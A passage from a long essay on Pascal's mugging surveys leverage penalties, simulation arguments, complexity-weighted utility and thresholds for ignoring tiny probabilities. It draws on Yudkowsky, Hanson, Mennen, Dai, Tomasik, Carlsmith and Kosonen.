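The mugger objects that if Yudkowsky would take the offer seriously after seeing the sky open, he can imagine seeing it and work backwards to what he ought to believe now. Yudkowsky replies that somebody has to show him the evidence, and that imagining it isn't enough. He admits that this is incoherent but thinks it excusable in a reasoner with limited computing power. He compares it to giving a theorem even odds, then becoming 90 per cent confident once somebody points out a lemma that implies it.

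Mennen argues that the comparison fails because a person only has to think of the lemma, not observe anything. Suppose a person thinks there is a one in 10^12 chance of seeing the sky open, and after seeing it would give the mugger a one in a thousand chance of being honest. The person's present credence that the mugger is honest must then be at least 10^-15. Someone whose credence really was 1/3↑↑↑3 would have a probability of at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3, which is effectively zero, of reaching 10^-15 by good reasoning.

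In another of Mennen's examples, the mugger says, with the sky still open, that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then some other surprising claim is true too. Later, a third party offers the agent a bet on that claim. Most people would think they had learned something useful and would take the bet at good enough odds. An agent that stuck to its leverage penalty would think it had learned nothing, because the tip is useful only if the mugger is honest.

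Mennen seems right about this, which largely rules out Yudkowsky's preferred reaction. An agent can use the penalty consistently only if it ignores the tip and keeps insisting that the mugger is lying, even while it pays. The agent treats the mugger more reasonably than the Muggle does, but it holds the same beliefs.

### Refusing as a policy

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has the same reactions as most people and explains them without a leverage penalty. He would refuse to pay in the alley, though he thinks the chance that the man is a Matrix Lord is far higher than five in a googolplex. He would pay once the sky had opened.

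For Mowshowitz, the mugger's incentive to lie changes if he can open the sky. Mowshowitz thinks of his own decision as the output of a general procedure, which other people can predict and exploit. Muggers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. If people gave money to anyone who named a large enough number, many muggers would name one. A man who can open the sky has no need to lie for five dollars, so paying him does not encourage impostors.

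Mowshowitz splits the leverage penalty into two pieces of advice. The first is not to reward people for saying larger numbers. A pamphlet that mentions 20,000 birds deserves more concern than one that mentions 2,000 only if somebody can check the figure. The second is to apply Bayes' rule properly, since claims to enormous influence are usually false.

This explains well why sensible people refuse, but it does not solve the original problem. Yudkowsky objected that Mowshowitz's reasons concern the ordinary world. For an agent without a leverage penalty, a small chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any number of wallets lost to impostors. Mennen similarly argued that an agent that valued the lives in proportion to their number would keep paying the impostors and then look for more money to give them.

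Mowshowitz answered that his choice is also linked to the choices of people in other simulated worlds, and of the Matrix Lords themselves. If they all paid such muggers, he suggested, their civilisations might never build a Matrix. The stakes are then enormous on both sides, but nothing determines which side's are larger, so the agent's choice again depends on tiny differences between remote hypotheses. The policy also doesn't help an agent that thinks of an outer world unprompted, because no one's incentives are involved.

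### Payoffs that are not people

Hanson's argument depends on the number of people affected, so a mugger can avoid it by choosing a payoff that consists of something else. Vassar suggested in 2007 that the mugger could threaten to fill a factory farm in another dimension with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Another commenter proposed a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 human beings. Hanson's argument gives little reason to penalise that threat, because it involves only one mind and not a population of 3↑↑↑↑3 people to which the agent might have belonged.

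ArisKatsaris, in *Tactics against Pascal's Mugging*, complains that the argument treats "person" as a basic category of the universe. The argument should also work for an artificial intelligence that values only paperclips and hears that 3↑↑↑3 of them are about to be bent, even though a paperclip cannot wonder who it is. Yudkowsky's repair is to count nodes in the network of causes and effects instead of people. In a finite network, a randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others. Counting nodes covers the pigs and the paperclips, and also the giant mind if its importance comes from having a great many parts.

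The penalty does not cover the intensity of suffering. A commenter on *Tactics against Pascal's Mugging* imagines one person who suffers 3↑↑↑3 times as intensely as anyone has before. Only two people are involved, so the fact that the agent is the one with the choice is only one bit of evidence against the story. Restoring the penalty would require showing that so much suffering needs a correspondingly large number of parts.

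Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal more happy days in Pascal's own life, is an easier case. If the agent counts moments of life rather than lives, as Yudkowsky does when he counts centuries, then Pascal makes his choice on only one day out of 10^18. A random day of his life would almost certainly be a different one, so the same argument applies.

ArisKatsaris tries to do without points of view. His Law of Visible Impact lowers the prior probability of any hypothesis that implies high-impact events whose consequences nobody observes. If life arose easily, we would expect to see civilisations consuming the stars, and if time travel were easy, we would expect to see time travellers. Similarly, if Matrix Lords often tortured 3↑↑↑3 people for amusement, we might expect to be among the victims or at least to see some.

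One reader objected that this is a different argument. Hanson's argument treats the agent's own situation as evidence, whereas ArisKatsaris's lowers the prior directly, and a person could accept either without the other. His is also weaker against outer worlds. We would expect to see alien civilisations because they would be in the universe we can observe. But a hypothesis about a world that the agent cannot observe already implies that its events will be invisible, so failing to see them is hardly evidence against it.

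### Witnesses, tags and endless populations

ArisKatsaris also asks about bystanders. A passer-by who overhears the stranger's offer doesn't decide whether to pay, so the penalty seems not to apply, and the passer-by should seemingly hope the victim pays. Another reader imagines members of the crowd stepping forward to help, until they realise that interfering would make the rescue 3↑↑↑3 times less probable.

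A good answer to this objection is that passers-by are rare too. If each genuine decider has a hundred passers-by as witnesses, a random person has at most a 100c/N chance of being a witness, so the victim and the witnesses should reach nearly the same conclusion.

A commenter illustrated this with a lottery on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people. Catherine wins, and an official comes to ask for her identity card. On the same day, one person in every 3↑↑3 has dressed up as a lottery official to steal cards. There is one real official and an astronomical number of false ones, so Catherine and anyone standing beside her should agree that she should keep her card unless the prize is vastly more valuable than the card.

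A harder problem is that standard Solomonoff induction, which predicts using a complexity prior, weighs each program only by its length and whether it predicts what the agent perceives. A program in which the agent decides for 3↑↑↑↑3 people is not much longer than one in which the agent decides for nobody. The 2007 commenter who mentioned the Doomsday Argument pointed out that Hanson's reasoning requires a different or at least a modified method. One modification is to add to the program's length the bits needed to pick the agent out of the N people. Picking out a random person takes about log2 N bits, which lowers the probability by the required factor of N. But the one person who holds the button may take far fewer bits to pick out, which would make the penalty too small.

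The mugger can also say that the people he will save all know they are powerless. If each of them wears a tag, for example, an agent without one cannot be one of them. Whether a penalty remains depends on how the agent reasons about its own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, it treats itself as a random member of the world's population. If almost everyone in that population is tagged, the agent's lack of a tag is evidence against the hypothesis by a factor of about N, so the penalty remains.

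Under the rival self-indication assumption, a world gains probability in proportion to the number of people in it who have exactly the agent's experiences. The tagged world and an ordinary world in which the stranger is lying each contain one such person, so the tagged people make no difference and the factor of 1/N disappears. It returns only if there may also be worlds where vast numbers of people have the agent's experiences and are all deceived, since those worlds gain a factor of about N. One participant in the 2013 discussion noted that Hanson accepts the self-indication assumption, so his version of the penalty would have to work this way.

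The derivation fails for infinite populations. Suppose people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and person 1 decides for the first million people, person 2 for the next million, and so on. Each person's fate has only one decider, yet everyone decides for a million people. The same arrangement works with 3↑↑↑3 in place of a million. No one is in a rare position, so there is nothing to penalise. Yudkowsky suspects that the fault lies with infinity. He also suggests that each world might have a fixed amount of "reality fluid" divided among its inhabitants, which would make some people in an infinite population count for less than others.

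### Choosing a prior for its consequences

Some philosophers call it dogmatic to give a hypothesis a very low prior because its truth would make an act enormously important. The obvious complaint is that an agent should first work out what the world is like and then decide what to do. An agent who applies this penalty instead starts with a decision it wants to avoid and adjusts its beliefs to rule that decision out.

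Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to derive such a prior from experience. A person might learn from past decisions that the values of their acts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would make enormous values almost impossible. But a lifetime of ordinary decisions is weak evidence about sorcerers from other universes. Someone who inferred so much from it would also be too confident that nothing unprecedented will happen.

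A later defence on the Effective Altruism Forum instead makes the low prior a starting assumption, like Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. If a coin lands heads 99 times, we can predict heads on the next toss only if our prior favours simple patterns, because the odds would still be even if we treated every sequence as equally probable. We can't justify the razor from experience without already relying on it, and we keep it because we couldn't act without it. We might accept a prior against vast influence for the same reason, since expected utility is unusable without something like it.

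According to the defence, such a prior is also less restrictive than it seems. In a close election with N voters, one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of deciding the result, which affects about N people. A penalty proportional to influence leaves this case for voting intact. It excludes the argument that a vast payoff must be probable enough to matter because nobody can rule it out. For infinite payoffs, the defence's recommended probability is zero. One reader objected that this is incompatible with even minimal scepticism, because some deity might be deceiving us about everything.

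Unlike Occam's razor, a penalty on utility would make belief depend on values. This weakens the analogy between them, and the defence does not address it. Two people with very different values can share a preference for simplicity and reach the same beliefs from the same evidence. Under a utility penalty, an agent that cared only about paperclips would refuse to believe in a machine that could make a googolplex of them, while an agent indifferent to paperclips could examine the same machine and believe in it. Hanson's version is better here because it derives the penalty from how many people can be in a given position, which does not depend on what the agent wants. But it gives no protection where that counting argument doesn't apply.

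### Tomasik's deceived copies

Yudkowsky thinks the penalty has little to do with whether we live in a simulation. If we do not, our experiences are rare enough to show that we are Earthlings, despite the prior of 10^-68. If there are 10^20 simulated copies of each experience for every original, our expected influence on 10^80 centuries of life falls to about 10^60 centuries, which is still a great deal. But he argues that the penalty does not require anyone to believe in the copies when the stakes are as small as 10^80 centuries.

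Tomasik disagrees, arguing that simulations produce the same effect as the penalty "organically rather than in a forced way". A universe in which somebody can save N people by computer has immense computing power, and some of it will probably go into pranks, experiments and software tests. For each person who meets a genuine Matrix Lord with power over N people, there may be many who meet a false one, and their number should grow in proportion to N. The chance that the agent has met a genuine one is then about k/N for some constant k, so the expected number of lives saved is about k, whatever N is.

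The torn sky changes little on this view, since anyone who runs a simulation can tear the sky in it. ArisKatsaris's complaint about persons does not apply to the argument, because Tomasik counts only copies of the agent, meaning physical structures whose high-level decision-making mirrors the agent's. The copies must share the agent's perceptions and choices for some stretch of time, but their surroundings can differ.

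Tomasik applies the same reasoning to people who want to influence the far future. Tens of billions of people on Earth in the coming centuries may decide what happens to about 10^52 later people. Those later people, or other civilisations interested in how life begins, may simulate many Earths, in which case most people who seem to be in our position are simulated. He concludes that helping others in the short term matters relatively more than it seemed, though by his rough estimate influencing the far future still matters more.

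Yudkowsky had come close to this view. In a reply to Karnofsky, he wrote that under Hanson's adjustment, even medium-sized evidence for being able to affect 10^50 lives would mostly support the hypothesis that one is in an ancestor simulation. He joked that a truly effective charity should therefore improve the meals at decision theory conferences, which simulators would presumably find interesting enough to run many times. The reply is hard to reconcile with his claim that the penalty hardly interacts with simulations, unless 10^80 is a case in which we may take our surroundings at face value.

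How well Tomasik's argument protects the agent depends on the size of k, which he leaves open. Suppose there are f deceived copies of the agent for every person a genuine Matrix Lord could save. The genuine case is then one in about fN, and the expected number of lives saved is 1/f. If the agent's credence in the whole story is 10^-100, five dollars is still worth paying when 1/f is more than 2.5 × 10^97. Universes with room for 3↑↑↑↑3 people could contain an enormous number of pranks and still have few enough deceived copies per person to meet this condition. Hanson derives a c of about 100 by counting, whereas k depends on how the inhabitants of an outer world choose to use their computers.

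A hypothesis can also rule out pranks. Mennen describes one in which 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent exist and a disguised Matrix Lord approaches one of them. If that copy refuses to pay, he kills all the others, none of whom ever experiences or hallucinates anything similar. Mennen argues that the agent should settle its policy before it knows which copy it is. A policy of paying saves all the other copies no matter which one meets the Matrix Lord, so a leverage penalty has no random selection to apply to.

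A reader replied that the agent must also consider worlds where the muggers are lying, because its policy makes every deceived copy there pay as well. Let q be the probability of Mennen's world and r the probability of a world with fN deceived copies. If five dollars is worth 0.0025 of a life, the policy gains qN lives in expectation and loses 0.0025rfN. N cancels, so the choice depends only on whether q is greater than 0.0025rf. Mennen conceded the point at first.

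Mennen's follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, withdraws the concession because the agent has to consider worlds of every size at once. It compares the resulting sum to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never converges. The leverage penalty limits how many people one agent can expect to decide for, but it gives no reason for the expected population to be finite. If utility is proportional to population, the expected utility of each act still has no definite value. An agent can avoid this problem by considering only the difference its own single act makes, which the penalty keeps finite. This doesn't work for an agent that chooses for all its copies, because the difference its policy makes grows with the number of copies, which the penalty doesn't limit.

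## Weighting people by how simply they can be located

The leverage penalty doesn't limit the total population, so Mennen's agent still had no definite expected utility. Wei Dai had already suggested a way around this in the 2007 discussion of Yudkowsky's post, which was to leave the agent's beliefs unchanged and put the penalty in its utility function. Each person's welfare counts for less the more bits it takes to specify that person, and the weights shrink fast enough that their sum is finite even for an infinite population.

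### From quantum branches to outer worlds

Dai began with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a measurement splits the universe into branches, one for each possible result. Each branch has a measure, equal to the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives to that result. If a photon has a 90 per cent chance of passing through a filter, the observer who sees it pass has nine times the measure of the one who sees it stopped. Dai thought that a person who accepts this interpretation should care about each of their future selves in proportion to its measure.

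Counting every branch equally would lead to absurd plans. Suppose a quantum device is about to show you 100 random digits, splitting you into 10^100 versions. If each version counted as a full person, you should wait to eat your ice cream until you had read the digits, because 10^100 people would then enjoy it instead of one.

Dai then weighted other people in the same way. Quantum measure may make no sense outside the Matrix, where the laws of physics could be different, so Dai replaced it with a measure that applies to any world a computer could describe. If it takes K bits to specify a person's world and L more to find the person in it, the person's weight is 2^-(K+L).

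The L bits work like an address. A program must detect where an address ends, so no address can be the beginning of another. If you choose the bits by tossing a coin, the chance of spelling out a particular address of L bits is 2^-L, and no series of tosses can start with two different addresses. The chances therefore add up to at most 1, so everyone in the world together weighs at most 2^-K.

Suppose an outer world takes 300 bits to specify and contains 2^400 people. If everyone counts equally, it contributes 2^-300 × 2^400 = 2^100 people to the agent's sum, or about 10^30. If each person is instead weighted by the 400 further bits needed to locate them, each weighs 2^-700, and the whole population weighs 2^400 × 2^-700 = 2^-300. Doubling the population would add one bit to the number needed to locate each person and leave the total unchanged, so size alone gives an outer world no advantage.

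The agent should count the 300 bits only once. If it thinks that only one world is real, 2^-300 is its credence that this world is the real one, and each inhabitant has a weight of 2^-400. If it thinks that every computable world exists, 2^-300 is how much it cares about this world.

### What the stranger can still offer

Unlike Yudkowsky's Muggle, an agent of this kind can accept its colleague's equations for dark energy as soon as the data support them, because a googolplex of descendants would have very small weights. Its expected utility also has a definite value if there is a limit to how well or badly off each person can be.

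But the cap on the stakes is high compared with the value of one person here. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and picking out one century since the Big Bang takes another 27. If those 295 bits are a person's address, that person has 2^-295 of our world's weight, but the stranger might save everyone in his world. If saving a life here costs $2,000, an agent that is sure of its own surroundings should pay him five dollars if its credence in his story is above about 2^-304.

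These rough figures suggest that the agent would behave fairly sensibly. If the story takes 332 bits, the agent refuses in the alley. Suppose the sky then tears open, which is a billion times as probable if the stranger is honest as if he is lying. The agent gains about 30 bits of evidence and pays. With a leverage penalty, it would have needed about 317 bits. The calculation favours the stranger, since it assumes that the people he saves carry the whole weight of their world. If they carry only a billionth of it, the agent needs another 30 bits of evidence before it pays.

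So Dai's proposal makes the sum converge, and the size of the stranger's number no longer matters, but the agent may still give most of its attention to outer worlds. In this respect it is much like an agent with a bounded utility function whose range is 2^295 lives.

It does avoid one fault of that function. Yudkowsky asked whether adding a very happy person to a universe of 100 even happier ones would make things worse by reducing the measure of the 100. Dai said it would not, because in a classical universe people are located by their position in space and time, and adding someone elsewhere does not lengthen the description of anyone else's position. Under this weighting, the value of a life therefore doesn't depend on how many Egyptians there were, as long as their presence does not change the shortest way of locating anyone.

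### Reality fluid

Yudkowsky reached a similar picture in 2013, starting from a question about what to believe. He asked what reality would have to be like for a complexity penalty and a leverage penalty to give the true frequencies. His best answer was a multiverse containing every computable world, where each world has 2^-K of "magical reality fluid", divided equally among its causal nodes. In a world with 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each node has 1/3↑↑↑3 of that world's fluid. He chose an obviously wrong name so that he would not mistake his confusion for a solution.

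Quantum mechanics gives the picture some support, since the total measure of the branches stays the same however often they divide. Infinite worlds are harder to fit in, because a fixed amount of fluid cannot be divided equally among infinitely many nodes. Any positive share would add up to infinity, and a share of zero would add up to zero. Yudkowsky suggested that either such worlds do not exist or some rule gives their parts unequal shares. Weighting by the length of Dai's addresses is such a rule, because some addresses are longer than others.

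The two schemes also differ when a world grows. Under equal division, every new node, even one in empty space, reduces the other nodes' share of the fluid. A world's value therefore depends on the fraction of its nodes that belong to good lives, much as it would for someone who cared about average welfare.

Yudkowsky thought this solution was a convenient patch but was "skeptical that this solution makes moral sense". Dai was sceptical too, but argued that we already weight minds by complexity. One can read a mind into the jostling atoms of a rock if the scheme of interpretation is complicated enough, and Dai suggested that we ignore these rock-minds because they take so many bits to specify. Denying that they exist at all would require a cut-off for how complicated an interpretation may be, while a weight that falls gradually with complexity would not.

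Dai also said that we must discount people somehow, because the sum does not converge otherwise, and that the only question is which discount to use. This is too strong, because a bounded utility function makes the sum converge without weighting people.

### Expanding space and giant arrows

Yudkowsky asked whether his existence was losing value as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. Dai replied that it was, but that everybody else's value was falling by the same factor, so no choice would change.

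This reply works well for choices between people who live at the same time in the same universe, but less well across time. A date twice as late takes about one more bit to write, so a person who lives 13.8 trillion years after the Big Bang has about a thousandth of the weight of someone alive today, even before counting the extra bits needed to specify a place in a larger space. The reply also fails between worlds, because the expansion of our universe doesn't change the addresses in another.

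Yudkowsky then imagined building a huge, uniquely structured arrow in orbit that pointed at him. A very simple program could scan the universe for the arrow and find him, and he asked whether that would make his life more valuable. Dai called this a more serious problem, but pointed out that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near him by almost the same factor.

That helps to keep the peace on Earth, but it gives people there a strong reason to build arrows. An arrow that took 40 bits off everyone's address would do as much good as multiplying the happy population by a trillion, even though it wouldn't change anyone's experience. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a later essay on measures in ethics, mentions an "obelisk-race", in which each civilisation should try to build the largest obelisk in the universe if the people beside it would be the simplest to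 locate.

The same essay mentions a stranger trick, "world-summoning by writing". Suppose we write out the program for a blissful world so many times that it becomes the most common long text in our universe. A short program could then simulate our universe, find the most common long text and run it. The blissful world would gain weight even if nobody here ran its program, so filling the galaxy with printed copies might be better than helping anyone in it.

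### Three happy rooms

Carlsmith examines this view in *On infinite ethics*, under the name "simplicity weighted utilitarianism". He imagines an endless line of numbered rooms with one person in each, and halves a room's weight for each extra digit in its binary number. But the number of rooms doubles with each extra digit, so the combined weight is the same for every number length and the total is infinite. Also counting the bits needed to mark where each number ends can make the total finite. Room 1 could then weigh 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 could weigh 1/8 each, rooms 4 to 7 could weigh 1/32 each, and so on, for a total of 1.

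Carlsmith's objections still apply after the repair. If only four people exist, all equally happy, moving them from rooms 100–103 to the first four rooms makes the world 1,600 times better. And if the first three people are happy and infinitely many others are as miserable as those three are happy, the world scores 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the three happy people outweigh all the miserable ones.

One reader of *On infinite ethics* replied that this objection still relies on counting people, which depends on where one draws the boundaries between them. The reader proposed caring instead about the total simplicity of good and bad experience. By that standard, the misery in the later rooms really is small. The reply shows that the view is consistent, but it doesn't give someone who finds it monstrous to neglect a person for living in room 5,000,000 any reason to change their mind.

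Carlsmith also notes that welfare could grow along the line as fast as the weights shrink. If the person in each room were better off than the person before by just enough to offset the smaller weight, every room would add the same amount and the total would be infinite again. A mugger could exploit this by threatening one easily located person with 3↑↑↑3 times the worst suffering anyone has known, a threat the leverage penalty also doesn't cover.

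A possible answer, which Carlsmith credits to discussion with Paul Christiano, is to weight moments of experience instead of whole lives. Perhaps a moment can hold only so much pleasure or pain, or a more intense moment takes correspondingly more bits to specify. Carlsmith thinks this avoids the hypothetical case. It concedes something to people who would bound utility, but a limit on how good one moment can be is much easier to believe than a limit on the value of everything.

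### Simulated people

A person in a simulation may be harder to locate than one outside it. In Tomasik's made-up example, a biological human might be the 10,481,284,089th person born since a certain year on the planet that started a civilisation. To find a simulated copy, one might also have to specify planet 5,381,320,108, compartment 82,201 and simulation 861. Those three numbers take about 58 bits, so the copy would get about 4 × 10^17 times less weight than the original.

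Weighting people by how simply they can be located affects Tomasik's argument that helping people in the short term does more good than it seems to, because many simulated copies of the helper do the same. If the copies and the people around them get very little weight, so does the extra good. But Tomasik points out that most beings in the far future would also be hard to locate, so they would get less weight too, and it would take a detailed calculation to tell whether short-term or far-future help loses more value.

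A large number of copies can make up for their small weights. If copies existed at every combination of those planets, compartments and simulations, together they would weigh about as much as the original. The same is true of brains that form by chance from scattered particles long after the stars have died. Giving the coordinates of one such brain would take a vast number of bits, but a program that can already find you might need only about 20 more to search for the first chance copy of your brain. That copy would still have about a millionth of your weight.

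If every computable world exists, the stranger may also have less power over his simulations than he thinks. A world he simulates has some weight through its own program whether or not he runs it, and his computer only adds to that weight. Suppose specifying the simulated world takes 250 bits directly and 340 bits by way of the outer world and his computer. He then controls about one part in 10^27 of its weight. The physicist Markus Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about what an agent should expect to experience next. On his approach, shutting down a simulation does not generally end its inhabitants.

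### Dense worlds and sparse ones

The weights have a limited total, so our universe's share limits how much more other worlds can matter. If our universe takes 250 bits to specify, its weight is 2^-250, and all the others combined can outweigh it by a factor of at most 2^250, or about 10^75. That is far smaller than 3↑↑↑3, but it still allows outer worlds to matter much more than ours.

Dai argued in the discussion of *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that they probably do. On this view, the density of valuable things in a universe matters more than its size. Our universe can perform perhaps 10^120 computing operations. Even if our descendants use them all, many plausible ways of spreading the weight over space and time would put more than 99 per cent of it on places with nothing of value in them. A universe with richer physics might have minds almost everywhere, so that nearly all its weight would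 fall on them.

A critic in the same discussion agreed that density matters but doubted that it could make a difference of several orders of magnitude, because a broad mixture of measures would include many that do not locate people by literal position. For example, a program could find people by searching for things that think, and so would give no weight to empty space. In a sparse universe, nearly all the value would come from measures of this kind.

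Suppose our universe and an outer world have equal weight. Minds could fill one part in 10^30 of ours and one part in ten of the other. The advantage of the outer world depends on how much of the weight goes to addresses that search for minds, with the rest spread evenly over space and time:

| Share of weight on addresses that search for minds | Value of the outer world relative to ours |
|---|---|
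| None | 10^29 |
| One millionth | 100,000 |
| 1 per cent | 11 |
| 50 per cent | 1.1 |

The critic is right that the ratio shrinks towards one as the mixture broadens. But under a strict complexity weighting, we can't choose the mixture. If describing a thinking thing takes 20 bits more than giving a position, its share of the mixture is about one millionth, and the ratio is again orders of magnitude, as Dai claimed. Dai also objected to blending the measures, and would rather count each separately in the decision. Both sides have to guess at the description lengths, since no computer can find the shortest program in every case, and nobody knows how few bits it takes to describe a mind in the language of physics.

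### Simplicity as a matter of taste

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, which is more troubling for values than for beliefs. If switching languages changes the relative complexity of two theories of the weather by 20 bits, enough observations will outweigh the difference. But the same 20-bit change in how simply two people can be located would change one person's weight relative to the other's by a factor of about a million, and no observation can show which language gives the right weights.

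*An attempted synthesis* concludes that the choice of measure is a value judgement. It denies that any reality fluid makes some people objectively more real than others, and also rejects Scott Garrabrant's proposal to care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. It argues that simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen physics succeed, and that someone who had not seen this might equally give more weight to dramatic, beautiful or just worlds.

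The author therefore spreads concern over many different weightings and gives mathematical simplicity only about 0.1 per cent. Each weighting can contribute no more than its share of the total. If space turned out to contain a hundred times as many stars, a weighting with a 2 per cent share would still have 2 per cent.

In practice, simplicity regains most of its influence, because we seem to live in a world with simple laws. The other weightings matter here only if acting in such a world is somehow the best way to serve them. For example, a deity in the most dramatic world might have made ours to raise worthy heirs, which would make the deity's world an outer world. The author gives each such story a 0.1 per cent chance, then divides by four because it is far-fetched. That leaves the other weightings with about 0.025 per cent against simplicity's 0.1, or a fifth of the total. The author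 then cuts that share to about 1 per cent, mainly because it is hard to know what would help in those worlds.

The author admits that the numbers are more or less made up. They illustrate how a person could take outer worlds seriously without letting them dominate their choices. But someone with different tastes could reach a figure much larger than 1 per cent, and the essay gives no argument that this person would be mistaken.

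## Leaving out tiny probabilities or unperceived worlds

A bounded utility function, a leverage penalty and Dai's weights all keep the stranger's story in the calculation but reduce what it contributes. An agent could instead leave some possibilities out, either by ignoring any hypothesis that is improbable enough or by giving no value to anything outside the world it perceives.

### A threshold for probabilities

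In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky wondered whether he ignores sufficiently small probabilities altogether. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) traces this idea back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game and thought that very improbable cases should be "counted for nulls" however large the payoff. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet's threshold was 1 in 144,768.

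The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore tiny probabilities but does not have to. He used this to give a value to the Pasadena game, whose possible results contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to its expected value. Adding these terms in a different order can produce any total. If the agent ignores results less probable than about one in two quadrillion, only fifty terms remain, and they add up to 0.68 in any order. Smith allows the threshold to vary between situations, and thinks it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. His version is therefore more useful to an agent like de Blanc's, which considers infinitely many hypotheses, than to someone who only has to answer the stranger.

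Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that agents ought to ignore tiny probabilities, though each may choose their own threshold. His is about one in two quadrillion (5 × 10^-16), because he treats fifty tails in a row from a fair coin as negligible. His threshold is more credible than the much higher ones of Buffon and Condorcet, since people sensibly insure against one-in-a-million risks.

Kosonen describes a case in which maximising expected utility almost certainly works out worst over many choices, contrary to a common argument in its favour. Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers agony for fifty years, and then he makes the offer again. If it lands heads, he creates a thousand googolplex happy planets. Even if people accept all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. An agent who ignores probabilities below a threshold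 refuses, but an agent with an unbounded utility function accepts every time, and the almost certain result is a billion years of torture.

The threshold also gives the agent's sums a definite value. At most two quadrillion rival hypotheses can each have a probability of one in two quadrillion, so the agent never has to add up an infinite series. Infinite rewards with probabilities below the threshold drop out too, since zero times infinity counts as zero. Hájek and Jackson mention this way of resisting Pascal's wager, but note that it may seem dogmatic to give God's existence a probability of zero. An agent with a threshold can avoid this dogmatism by believing that the stranger might be honest while declining to act on that possibility.

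The agent behaves strangely near the threshold. If the stranger's story starts at 332 bits, the agent pays nothing until it has about 281 bits of evidence. Just past that point, all 3↑↑↑↑3 lives count, and the agent would give him everything it owns. In the chain of trades that multiplies the lives saved by 10 and the probability by 0.99, it accepts the first 3,505 trades and refuses the next, however many lives that trade adds. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further drawbacks: below the threshold, the agent does not care how small a risk is or how bad the result would be, and it will not bet on an ignored possibility at any odds.

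### Splitting an outcome

The agent needs a list of outcomes to compare with its threshold, and a finer list makes each outcome less probable. Suppose the threshold is Buffon's 1 in 10,000, and an operation has a 1 per cent chance of saving a patient. The agent could describe success in several ways:

| How the agent describes success | Number of outcomes | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| The patient lives | 1 | 1 in 100 |
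| The patient lives and wakes in a given hour of the day | 24 | 1 in 2,400 |
| The patient lives and wakes in a given minute of the day | 1,440 | 1 in 144,000 |

With the finest description, every successful outcome falls below the threshold, and the agent sees no point in operating. The same problem still arises with Monton's threshold, but only when outcomes are described more finely. If someone tosses a coin 51 times in the next room and the agent includes the results in its description, even a certain rescue is divided into more than two quadrillion outcomes, each too improbable to count.

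Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Waking at a different minute would then usually not count as a different outcome for the patient. This suggestion does not help with a game described by Pruss (2022), in which a machine picks a whole number at random, from −1 up to some large limit, and pays that many dollars. If the limit is 20,000, the average prize is $9,999.50, but each result has a probability of only 1 in 20,002. Since the agent prefers more money to less, these are all different outcomes, and under Buffon's threshold the agent should ignore every one of them.

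Lowering the threshold until some outcomes count would solve this case, but it wouldn't help when a dart lands on a board where every point has a different value, because each point has a probability of zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes merging neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold. In Pruss's game, a band of 100 neighbouring prizes has a probability of about 1 in 200, which is easily enough to pass. But somebody has to decide how wide a band can be. Ordinary disasters might make a band for "a thousand lives or more" probable enough to pass the threshold, and if that band also included the stranger's 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, its average value would be enormous.

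Pruss also considers ignoring outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. In his game, that would exclude just two of the 20,002 results. He objects that the rule doesn't specify which outcomes to ignore first. The order makes little difference in his game, but it matters a great deal if one of the outcomes is the stranger keeping his promise.

### Versions of the rule

Kosonen distinguishes several ways of making the rule precise:

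| Version | What the agent does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ignores outcomes below the threshold | Sees no difference between a tiny chance of a prize and no chance |
| Lexical | Does the same, but uses the ignored outcomes to break ties | Can prefer a gamble that is never better and sometimes worse |
| State | Ignores improbable states of the world instead of outcomes | Can have circular preferences or prefer a plainly worse gamble |
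| Tail | Ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes | Can pay for what it could have kept for free |
| Stochastic | Values an extreme outcome no more highly than the best level it has a non-negligible chance of reaching, and treats extreme losses similarly | Has the same problem as the tail version |

To fix the problem with the naive version, Monton suggested a separate rule against choosing an option that is never better and sometimes worse than another. He also argued that expected utility theory has the same fault. If a prize depends on a dart hitting one exact point, the chance of winning is zero, so the theory gives the bet no value.

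Breaking ties is not enough, as a simple lottery shows. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 3 per cent:

| Gamble | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is better than A if the number is 50 and the same otherwise. But the agent ignores the $100 prize in both, because its probability is only 1 per cent in A and 2 per cent in B. Among the remaining numbers, A pays $10 on 50 out of 99, an average of $5.05, while B pays $10 on 49 out of 98, an average of $5. The agent prefers A because raising the prize on number 50 in B removed that number from the calculation.

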